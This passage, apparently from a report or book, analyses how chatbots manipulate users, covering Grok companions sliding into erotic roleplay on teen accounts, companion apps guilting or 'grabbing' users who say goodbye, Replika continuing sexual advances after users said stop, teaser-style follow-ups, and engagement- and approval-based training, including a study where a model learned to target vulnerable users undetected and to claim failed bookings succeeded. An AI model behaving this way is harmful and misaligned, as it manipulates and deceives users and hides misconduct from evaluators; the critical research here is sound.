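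### What happened with teenagers' accounts

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, addressed that concern in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). It tested Grok from November 2025 to January 2026 with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. The testers used the app, the website and Grok's account on X, the social network that Musk also owns. They tried free and paid plans, with Kids Mode on and off.

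By then Ani and the other adult companions had streaks as well as levels. Keeping up a streak unlocked clothing, while talking to a companion and doing things it "likes" raised the relationship level. The app also sent notifications inviting users to continue conversations, including sexual ones. Grok's website did not ask for the user's age, and the app accepted any birth date the user typed. A 14-year-old could therefore get access to an adult companion more easily than to its unlockable clothing.

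Teenagers who gave their real age in the app could use only one companion, Good Rudi, the storytelling version of the red panda. This limit also failed in long conversations, where Good Rudi began to reply in the adult companions' voices and take part in erotic roleplay, even in Kids Mode. A test of only a few messages would have missed this. Common Sense Media does not suggest that xAI designed it as a reward, and the app did not advertise it at any level. But the effect on users was similar, because more time in the chat led to content the app was supposed to withhold.

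The testers also found that Grok treated "edgy" messages as play. When they used a 14-year-old's account in Kids Mode to ask for a joke about obese people, Grok supplied one. Common Sense Media wrote that Grok seemed to treat such messages as chances to sound smart or "win the interaction". Grok didn't refuse, so this is related to gamified refusal but isn't an example of it. It does suggest that a model with a playful persona may never decline if it treats every provocation as an invitation to banter.

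The assessment is good evidence that these failures occurred, but much weaker evidence of how often. It gives examples without failure rates or the length of Good Rudi's conversations before they changed. The failures are more worrying because the testers avoided sophisticated attacks that most teenagers could not carry out. The claim that streaks and levels create dependency is an inference from the design, since tests by people posing as teenagers can't show how weeks of use affect real teenagers.

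The findings describe Grok as of 16 January 2026, and the companions may have changed since. The xAI replies that Common Sense Media and reporters recorded that month were about Grok's images, not its companions. Some evidence suggests that sexual content stayed commercially important. In June 2026, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) covered a report that "not safe for work" uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. That figure covers more than companions, but it suggests that stricter limits could greatly reduce Grok's use.

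### Paying to get past a limit

xAI's response to the misuse of Grok's image tool shows how a paywall can stand in for a protection. In late December 2025, many people on X were asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of a sample of 20,000 images from that period showed people in minimal clothing.

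On 9 January 2026 xAI limited Grok's image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. Citizen Digital's *Grok limits AI image editing to paid users after nudes backlash* quotes Grok's message to users about the change, which ended with "You can subscribe to unlock these features."

This message would pass the wording codes proposed earlier, because its wording makes clear what the user has to do. The problem is the condition, since the reason not to undress someone in a photograph is that the person hasn't agreed to it, and a subscription doesn't change that. The British prime minister's office made a similar point when it said the change turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

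The best defence of the paywall is that it made users easier to trace. Subscribers had given X their payment details, so they risked more by misusing the tool. Refuge, a British charity for survivors of domestic abuse, conceded that the change might slightly reduce the number of images and improve traceability, but called it "the monetisation of abuse". Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, was less convinced. He told Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photographs users had altered, told Nolan that many of the accounts responsible already had paid verification.

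The paywall also applied only where the images were most visible. TechSpot noted that people who didn't pay could still make images in the separate Grok app, which did not post them publicly.

On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images to show real people in revealing clothing for any user, including paid subscribers (quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X also blocked users from generating such images on its platform in places where they are illegal.

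Much of the fall in the share of images showing people in minimal clothing probably came before the full restriction could have had any effect, since AI Forensics found that the share was already below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. The paywall may have helped, or xAI may have changed something else without announcing it. The figure covers only what Grok posted on X, and AI Forensics reported that the app and website could still produce far more explicit material.

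Journalists then tested whether Grok would still make such images. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* gives the results:

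| Dates in January 2026 | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable. Reuters could not determine whether the lower rate in the second batch was due to changes to the model, changes to xAI's policy or chance. Chance is plausible with so few prompts, but it can't explain the gap between Grok and its rivals, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined all the identical or nearly identical requests. xAI repeatedly sent the stock reply "Legacy Media Lies" when Reuters asked about the results.

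Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times across the two batches, but it described the request as inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it gave no sign of a limit and instead returned nothing, a generic error or pictures of somebody else. A user who sees an error message will probably assume that something broke and try again.

People have since sued xAI over the images, and xAI has sued a user, according to Masnick and Bode's *Grok stories*.

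### When the layout works against the protection

An interface can also weaken a protection without a game or a payment. ChatGPT's break reminder, for example, has a prominent button for continuing and puts the option to leave in small print. This layout fits badly with OpenAI's stated aim. Madhyamam's *OpenAI adds "take-a-break" prompts to ChatGPT, aims to curb emotional over-reliance* quotes the company as saying it cares more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for" than about time spent.

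The button labels are also a problem. "Keep chatting" describes what the button does, but "This was helpful" sounds like a review of the reminder, so someone who wants to stop but found the reminder annoying has no accurate option. If OpenAI counts clicks on "This was helpful" as praise, it may overestimate how much people like the feature.

This is a much milder case than Grok's. The reminder interrupts the session, and anyone can close the window. Joshi and colleagues judged the layout by its appearance and did not measure how many people took a break. Their picture comes from OpenAI's announcement, so it shows the design at launch, which OpenAI may have changed since. Testing the reminder against a version with two equally prominent buttons, "Keep chatting" and "Stop for now", would show whether the layout makes any difference.

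### When a game is fair

It would be patronising to treat every locked outfit as harmful, because many adults enjoy earning things in games, including things that other people consider silly or distasteful. Some adults want fewer limits. The title of Novak's (2026) article, *I Want Everything Completely Uncensored*, comes from a complaint about Grok that Novak obtained from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Rauh and colleagues note that many users were distressed when Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023.

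Joshi and colleagues accept that gamified features are not always harmful, but say designers should make them primarily serve the user, let people opt out, and disclose their purpose and how they play on human psychology. These are good rules for a game that an adult has chosen, but they don't go far enough when a limit protects someone else. A user can fully understand the game, enjoy it and still use it to harm a person in a photograph.

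For those limits, the condition has to match the reason:

| What the app withholds | Why | A condition that fits | A condition that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual roleplay | The user may be a child | A reliable age check | A relationship level or streak |
| A sexualised edit of a real person's photo | The person has not agreed | That person's consent | A subscription |
| A new hat for the companion | The company wants revenue, or the game needs a prize | Payment or points | None, since the hat is harmless |

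A condition for lifting a limit can partly serve the limit's purpose. A payment card is some evidence that a user is an adult, though teenagers can borrow one, and it may deter some abuse by making users traceable. In such cases the company should be able to explain how much protection the condition provides and what other safeguards provide the rest, not just say that the feature is for subscribers.

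The hardest case is probably a companion chatbot for adults that checks ages properly and then puts sexual content behind levels. The age check addresses the risk to children, so the levels don't sell a way around that protection, but they still pressure adults to keep playing. The company could test whether users want the levels by letting verified adults turn them off and get the same content immediately, at the same price. Those who enjoy earning the content could leave the levels on. If nearly everyone turns them off, the levels were mainly a way to keep people in the app.

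## How chatbots override a user's own "no" or goodbye

A chatbot overrides a limit the user has set if it ignores that limit or makes the user argue, apologise or pay before it stops.

The evidence is stronger here than for refusals that invite another try. A goodbye is easy to find in a conversation, so researchers can count how often companion chatbots resist one and test whether this keeps users talking.

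### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to chatbots, though they don't have to. De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that nearly a quarter of users of three companion apps announced that they were leaving, and that they were more likely to do so after a long conversation. The announcement gives the app a last chance to persuade them to stay.

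To see what apps do with that chance, the researchers tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and a wellness app called Flourish. A GPT model played the user. After the companion had replied to four messages, the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the response. They did this 200 times per app, in a new account or a fresh conversation each time, which gave 1,200 farewells. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies and agreed on nearly all of them. They found six tactics:

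| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going", after grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
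| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the previous topic | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used more than one tactic.

The study's headline figure is that 37 percent of replies were manipulative, or 374 of 1,000 replies from five apps. This excludes the sixth app, Flourish, which produced no manipulative replies. With Flourish included, the figure is 31 percent. The paper's closing discussion also says "nearly half", which its counts don't support. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, which announces a talk by De Freitas in August 2026, says "over one-third".

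The rate varied widely between apps: 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so the rates for those apps partly reflect which characters they picked.

About a quarter of the five apps' replies would still count as manipulative even if every reply like "You're leaving already?" were innocent. Some of those replies might be ordinary good manners, since friends say the same thing without meaning to trap anyone, and a companion that replied "Session ended" would seem cold. But it is hard to see a character as innocent when it grabs the user's arm four messages into the first conversation.

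The audit can't show what causes the behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers instructed the characters to resist, trained them in a way that rewarded resistance, or never noticed it. Flourish does show that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them.

### Whether these replies keep people talking

The paper's abstract mentions four experiments, apparently counting the audit, but only three had human participants. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that the researchers had built on GPT-4. They then had to send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of the first five tactics in the table, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

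The researchers tested five of the six tactics, and all five kept people talking longer. They did not test the sixth, ignoring the goodbye, although Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports that all six had this effect. The last column below comes from the third experiment, in which different people rated the same tactics.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Seconds stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
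|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The study's best-known claim, that manipulative farewells increase engagement "by up to 14x", comes from the first column of numbers. After a neutral farewell, people sent 0.23 further messages on average, so most sent none. After a farewell that hinted at one more thing, they sent 3.60, an increase of 3.37 messages, which is a little over 14 times 0.23. By the same measure, the other tactics increased messages by roughly three to six times.

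A large multiple is easy to reach from such a small baseline. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added about three messages and 80 seconds. That is not much for one evening, but it may add up for someone who says goodnight to a companion every day. The participants were also leaving because the study told them to. Outside the study, people might ignore Jessie if they had a bus to catch, or stay much longer if they were lonely.

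Participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt on reading Jessie's reply, and the researchers checked which of these feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for it when Jessie hinted at one more thing. Anger went with more messages and more words under all five tactics, but not with more time, which suggests short, irritated replies. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increase. These findings are less certain than the message counts because the researchers assigned the replies at random but could not assign the feelings.

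The conversations fit this account. The researchers read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant had sent at least one more message. Everyone in the "one more thing" group showed curiosity, often by asking what it was. Across all five groups, 43 percent replied politely, and one person whom Jessie had "grabbed" offered to come back after 8 p.m. Three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that counts only messages would record these repeated goodbyes as engagement.

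The second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether hinting at one more thing works only after a long conversation. The hint was equally effective after five minutes and after 15, and it again made people more curious without making the chat more enjoyable. So the tactic can work on someone who has no attachment to the chatbot, but 15 minutes is too short to show how pleading or guilt affects someone who has spent months with a companion.

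According to the HBS announcement, curiosity does less to keep people in the chat when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. If so, telling users about the tactic could weaken it.

### What the company risks

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented companion app. They rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, and said whether the company should be liable or deserved to be sued.

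People reacted badly to restraint and emotional neglect on every measure. On a 100-point scale, agreement that the company deserved to be sued rose from 17 after a neutral farewell to 37 after restraint and 31 after neglect. Pressure to respond made people more inclined to leave the app and criticise it. "You're leaving already?" raised only the liability rating, from 58 to 66.

Hinting at one more thing was the most effective tactic, and it carried no significant penalty on any measure, even though participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Participants were only saying what they would do with an imagined app they had never used, and people who are attached to a companion may put up with far more. But if real users react similarly, complaints and cancellations will push companies to remove the grabbing and pleading while keeping the hint, so user anger is not a reliable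 way to expose the most effective tactic.

### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

A 15-minute chat with Jessie leaves out the relationship that makes companions distinctive. Yixin Chen and Hiniker studied that relationship more directly, among young adults who had dated AI companions. Of the 16 participants, 13 shared chat excerpts, and ten were still in the relationship. Chen and Hiniker use their findings to define relationship-based deceptive patterns as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own.

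The definition covers some older tricks, such as confirmshaming. With companion chatbots, the user also has a partner that can appear to have needs. One participant's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and never accepted her answer. Another participant mentioned being tired of studying, and his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. The participant immediately asked what was worrying it.

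That second companion was ChatGPT. Three of the 16 participants had relationships with ChatGPT, and others had them with Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. A general assistant can therefore behave like a companion if a user treats it as one, although the user's instructions may shape what it says.

The clearest link to money came from a woman whose AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued. She then had to win him back, which quickly used up her free messages for the day, and the app charged for more. Even if nobody planned this, the company can profit from the quarrels, which gives it a reason not to fix them.

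Other companions resisted a user's "no". One woman told hers to stop making sexual remarks over dinner. It apologised, then started again. Another argued with her companion about the same problem and was told that sexuality was part of his nature. A third woman doubted her decision to delete the app because of her companion's farewell.

The companion that threatened suicide was the same one that apologised over dinner. It was a user-made character on Character.AI, based on a figure from a novel who has a mental illness. The user hadn't read the book and took him for a gentleman. The persona may explain the threat, but it doesn't excuse the platform, which could allow possessive characters and still make sure they accept a break-up. The user said the experience left her afraid to try an AI relationship again.

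The screenshots make these accounts more reliable than memory alone, because they record what the chatbot wrote. But participants chose which excerpts to share, and Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online. The 16 participants also used 14 chatbots, which leaves too little data on each to tell which are worst. Chen and Hiniker write that companions ended nearly every exchange with a question, but this is their general observation, and they didn't measure how often it happened.

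The definition is useful but hard to apply in borderline cases. A companion that remembers a birthday also appeals to the impulse to build a relationship, and that may be just what the user wants. Behaviour after a "no" is easier to judge, because once a user has said to stop, it doesn't much matter whether the next advance was meant to be affectionate.

### Sexual advances that continued after users objected

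Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, searched Google Play Store reviews of Replika for complaints about sexual harassment by the chatbot. They started with 154,315 English reviews written between September 2017 and October 2023, then removed very short and very long ones and kept only those with a negative tone, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as harassment complaints. The researchers read the flagged reviews and rejected 240, leaving 800.

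In 177 of the 800 reviews (22 percent), users described sexual behaviour that persisted, often after they had objected. One user wrote that the chatbot tried to have sex "after I said no several times". In 85 reviews, features that should have helped did not work, and the advances continued after users downvoted the messages, typed "stop" or changed the relationship setting. One user chose the "brother" setting to avoid flirting, but the chatbot still flirted with them.

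These failures are worse than an ordinary lapse because the company presented the controls as the solution. Replika's website says that users can "teach" the chatbot to behave properly, according to Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims*. The company did not respond to Live Science's request for comment. Teaching is the wrong model for consent because a downvote may improve the chatbot eventually, but someone who types "stop" needs the next message to be different.

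In 93 reviews, users complained that the chatbot started romantic or sexual conversations and the app then asked them to subscribe to continue. Razi suspects that training also contributes, saying in Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* that companies are probably training chatbots on their own users' conversations without screening out harmful ones. A model that learns from users who enjoy sexual messages could go on to send such messages to people who don't. This is plausible, but reviews aren't enough to confirm it.

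Reviews can't show how common the problem was, either. Of 800 reviews that the researchers selected because they complained of harassment, 22 percent described a persistent disregard for the user's boundaries. The university's press release gives this as "22% of users." Those 800 reviews are about 2 percent of the negative reviews and half a percent of all the reviews collected. The share of users affected could be higher or lower, since most people never write a review and angry people are more likely to.

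The selection probably also missed some complaints. To save money, the researchers dropped reviews of more than 68 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have been the most detailed. They read every review that GPT-3.5 flagged but, apart from a trial sample of 500, did not check the roughly 34,000 it didn't flag.

A review also gives only the user's side of a conversation, from memory. It rarely includes the exact messages or the user's age, and 317 of the 800 reviews were too vague to classify further. Some reviewers believed that Replika's staff were watching them through the camera because the chatbot had said so. They may have reported its words accurately but been wrong about what was happening.

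The complaints increased around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies. They peaked that December, at about 3 percent of the month's reviews, when erotic selfies became available for male avatars. They fell after Italy's data protection authority took action and the company then restricted sexual features. Other things changed in the same period, including press coverage. But bad publicity would normally increase complaints, so the fall suggests that the company could reduce the behaviour when it had to.

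### Teasers and follow-up questions in general assistants

General assistants can prolong a conversation by ending each answer with a question or an offer, so that there is never an obvious place to stop. This is milder than begging the user to stay, which they seldom do. Companion chatbots also end answers this way. When one participant in Chen and Hiniker's study told his companion that he felt better, it asked whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief".

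The more troublesome version is a teaser, which hints at something valuable but withholds it. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) summarises an experiment by Lila Shroff of the Atlantic, in which ChatGPT kept offering headache remedies, each supposedly faster than the last. The article calls this "chatbait". MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a user who asked ChatGPT about a shaggy haircut called a wolf cut. ChatGPT ended its answer by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin the cut, but didn't say what it was.

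This is the same device as "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The user hasn't said goodbye, but the teaser comes right after an answer, when they are likely to leave. The farewell experiments give some reason to think it works, since curiosity kept people in the conversation after only five minutes with a chatbot they had never used before. But those experiments tested a companion's farewells, not teasers that follow haircut advice. The ChatGPT examples come from a journalist and from users who posted screenshots, so they don't show how often it produces teasers or whether people stay longer as a result.

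Follow-up offers are often useful. Many people don't know what an assistant can do, and someone who has just received a recipe may welcome an offer to turn it into a shopping list. A question can also help people take in information. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Q&A Boost Engagement?* describes experiments with health messages in Michigan and Ghana, based on the idea that asking a question before giving the answer can make people curious enough to want it. Katy Milkman, one of the researchers, argues that a little friction sometimes helps when people have too much information. In those experiments the answer followed the question, whereas a chatbot's teaser withholds the answer until the user sends another message.

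### Telling an offer from a teaser

A tester can tell an offer from a teaser by deleting the last line of the reply and checking whether the rest fully answers the user's question. If it does, the last line is probably an offer of something new. If the deleted line pointed to something that belonged in the answer, it was a teaser. For example, advice about a haircut should include a warning about a mistake that can ruin it. The teaser is about as long as that warning would have been, so the chatbot didn't leave the warning out to save space.

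The wording of the offer also matters, because people can only decline sensibly if they know what they are declining. Users can see what they would get from "Would you like help describing the cut to a stylist?" but not from "Want to know the secret photographers use?" A better ending for the haircut answer might be "If your hair is curly, tell the stylist, because it will look shorter once it dries. I can also help you describe the cut."

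Chatbots sometimes have good reasons to hold information back. A tutoring chatbot may give a hint first because the student asked to learn, and a chatbot may keep its answer short and offer the details separately because the user wanted a short answer. It may also need to ask a question before it can answer, such as which country's tax rules apply. In each case, the delay serves the user's goal, and a user who says "just tell me" should get the answer.

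A tester who judges one reply at a time will miss some of the problem. A single offer of a shopping list is helpful, but an offer after every message can become the kind of coaxing that Chen and Hiniker describe. The tester should therefore decline the offer and check whether the chatbot repeats it. If the chatbot says "no problem" and then makes the same offer two messages later, it is still overriding a "no".

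A goodbye calls for a stricter standard, since the user has said the conversation is over. Any chatbot should still respond if the goodbye sounds like a suicide note, and a travel assistant should still mention that a booking isn't confirmed. But the travel assistant can put the warning in its farewell, so that the user can leave without sending another message: "Your booking isn't confirmed yet, so you'll need to pay by midnight. Goodnight."

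## Why engagement measures reward a weak refusal

If a refusal invites another try and the user tries again, the chatbot receives more messages than it would after a refusal that settled the matter. A company that judges its chatbot by message counts may therefore mistake the weaker refusal for an improvement, even if all its employees want the limit to hold.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose the clothing shop's chatbot gives away the staff discount code in 5 percent of attempts, because its replies are partly random. Let p be this chance, r the retry rate, and S the session failure rate.

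The chatbot may give up the code at once, with probability p. Otherwise it refuses, and the customer tries again with probability r. That customer is now back at the start, with the same chance S of getting the code in the end. So S = p + r(1 − p)S, which rearranges to:

S = p / (1 − r(1 − p))

The expected number of attempts, N, follows in the same way. Every customer makes one attempt and returns to the start with probability r(1 − p), so N = 1 + r(1 − p)N, or:

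N = 1 / (1 − r(1 − p))

The figures below are illustrative, not measurements.

| Refusal | p | r | Attempts per conversation | Session failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5% | 20% | 1.2 | 6% |
| Coy | 5% | 80% | 4.2 | 21% |
| Coy, with a limit that never gives way | 0% | 80% | 5.0 | 0% |

A tester who sends each request once will see the chatbot refuse 95 percent of the time with either the plain or the coy wording. But over 1,000 conversations, the plain version reveals the code about 62 times and the coy version about 208 times. The coy version also draws more than three times as many attempts.

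The last row shows that the shop can't remove the incentive just by strengthening the limit. A false hint brings in the most messages because users never get the code that would lead them to stop asking.

Companies usually compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, which assigns users to one version or the other at random. The effect of coy wording would be diluted across a whole product, because only some conversations include a refusal. If the average conversation has ten user messages and 2 percent of conversations include a refused request, the coy wording adds about 0.6 percent to the message count, which a company might overlook. If 20 percent of conversations include one, as might happen on a companion app with strict limits on sexual content, it adds nearly 6 percent.

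### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that p and r stay constant and that each attempt is independent of the last. They also leave out anything the customer does after getting the code or giving up.

In practice, p may well rise during a conversation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Grok's Good Rudi character showed the same weakness. Suppose p starts at 5 percent and rises by five points with each attempt. The session failure rate is then about 8 percent for the plain refusal and 45 percent for the coy one. A tester who sends each request only once would still see a refusal 95 percent of the time.

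The value of p may also fall. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's social chatbots, reports that models strongly mimic the style of earlier turns. A chatbot that has refused firmly three times may therefore be more likely to refuse firmly a fourth time, and one that has been teasing the user will probably keep teasing.

If some requests are much easier to get through than others, retries do less damage than the formula implies. If a chatbot always refuses 90 percent of requests and gives way half the time on the other 10 percent, the chance of success on the first attempt still averages 5 percent. But raising the retry rate from 20 to 80 percent lifts session failure only from 5.6 to 8.3 percent. Average attempts per session rise from 1.2 to 4.7, so the company gains nearly all the extra messages.

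Differences between users have the opposite effect. If half of users have a retry rate of 20 percent and half have a rate of 80 percent, 13.5 percent of conversations fail, compared with the 9.5 percent the formula gives for the average rate of 50 percent. A few very persistent people can account for a large share of failures, and they may be the ones the limit was meant to stop.

### Selecting replies that keep people talking

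A chatbot can come to favour coy refusals even if no one at the company has thought about refusals. An early published example of how this could happen comes from the companion app Chai. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used the app's logs to build a reward model, which is a model that scores replies. They labelled a reply as engaging if the user went on to send more messages, and as unengaging if the conversation ended soon afterwards.

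The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Suppose three decline plainly and the fourth ends with "Try me again?" If users have tended to leave after plain refusals, the app will probably send the fourth. The paper doesn't discuss refusals, so this is an inference from the method. But it shows how a company could change the tone of its refusals without retraining the chatbot.

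Irvine and colleagues tested three versions of the reward model over 30 days, each against the same chatbot without one. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button for a new one. (The paper calls the use of this button the "retry rate", which is not the retry rate in the formulas above.)

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
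|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so a company that wants users to return has a reason not to maximise message counts. However, the retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, and the paper reads like a draft, with an "X" in place of several numbers elsewhere. Using button presses as the measure instead is also risky. People who have just been refused are likely to press the button, so a reward model trained to avoid presses may favour giving in.

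Training a reward model on engagement also doesn't require knowing why people stay. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from a group that included many heavy users. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to turn romantic. A researcher would need to separate these explanations, but a reward model trained on such logs could score romantic replies highly in either case.

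None of this makes manipulation inevitable. Of the five apps that produced manipulative replies in the later audit of farewells, Chai did so least often, although it may have changed its system by then.

### Training on approval

Thumbs-up buttons and star ratings record whether users liked a reply. Because people dislike refusals, training on these ratings mainly encourages a chatbot to give in, which tends to raise p in the formula. Training on continued conversation tends to raise r instead.

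Ratings, like satisfaction scores, are a poor guide to when a refusal is right. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, this was true even when people rated how ethically appropriate a reply was. The type of reply explained about 22 percent of the variation in those ratings, and the imagined motive explained only 0.04 percent. Nahar and colleagues warn that optimising for immediate satisfaction may push models towards wrong answers when they should decline.

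In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence. The original model almost always responded responsibly, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging those users.

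The most worrying result came when only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. A company could therefore weaken a protection for the people who most need it without changing its average scores.

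The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped more. In a ticket-booking setting, where the chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, filtering mostly stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

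Language models supplied all the users and ratings in these experiments, so the study shows what training on approval can produce but not how often it does so with real people. The exchanges were also only one or two turns long. When Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten turns, the process became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. A model would need to plan over many turns to keep a user trying through several refusals, unless it simply learned that a single refusal that invites another try scores well.

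A different kind of approval can teach a chatbot to end conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to attract "love" reactions. Users often give these as they are leaving, so the most heavily trained version used "bye" in 2.8 percent of its messages, up from 0.72 percent, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It sometimes said goodbye to people who weren't leaving. This was also a fault, but it shows that how a chatbot's behavior drifts depends on the signal the company chooses.

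### How GPT-4o passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

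In A/B tests, users preferred the updated ChatGPT's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process. It weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

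The episode concerned flattery, not refusals, but it is direct evidence that a version can do well on both ratings and return visits even when the company itself considers it worse. It also weakens the idea that measuring return visits instead of message counts solves the problem.

OpenAI promised to block future releases over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Less flattering models caused a different problem, because some users had become attached to the old one. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day. It also reported a revolt, partly over the colder personality of GPT-4o's successor.

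### Meta's engagement training

Meta has since published a much more detailed account of training for engagement. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was to increase how regularly and how much people used the characters. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the model they were tested against. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in regularity and 19.4 percent in amount of use.

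The main reward came from paid annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. The researchers also built models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but used these only to help select training examples because they considered them too easy to exploit for direct training. For example, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, so a model could earn a higher score by flattering people.

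Pushing engagement training too hard can reduce engagement. In 70.7 percent of comparisons on conversations from real users, the reward model scored one version's replies higher than the previous version's. That was well above the usual range, yet the amount of use fell by 2.9 percent. The team responded by capping this rate at 65 percent for later versions.

The share of ordinary user requests that the model wrongly refused also fell over the 15 versions, from over 20 percent to under 5 percent, and the model's tone became less preachy. Users benefit when a chatbot stops refusing harmless requests, and the annotators looked specifically for this fault. But Nie and colleagues give no matching figure for harmful requests that the model wrongly answered. They describe safety filters, human review and a requirement that each version pass adversarial testing before release. These safeguards may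 have worked well, but without that figure readers can't tell whether the model became better at distinguishing harmful requests or simply less inclined to refuse.

### What companies gain from engagement

Whether a company gains from an extra attempt depends on how it makes money. If the app shows advertisements in the chat, more messages mean more places to put them. If it limits free messages, a user who spends four attempts on a refused request reaches the limit sooner and sees an offer to subscribe. A customer who already pays a flat monthly fee brings in no extra revenue by asking again, and the company has to pay for the computing power used in each reply.

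Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, cites an estimate that fewer than 5 percent of companion-app users subscribe and argues that this makes the pressure to advertise structural. Advertising firms have begun selling space within chatbot conversations. Grok has an even lower share of paying users, at 1.6 percent. Pulse 2.0's *SpaceX* reports that it has 117 million users and about 1.9 million subscribers to its premium SuperGrok plans.

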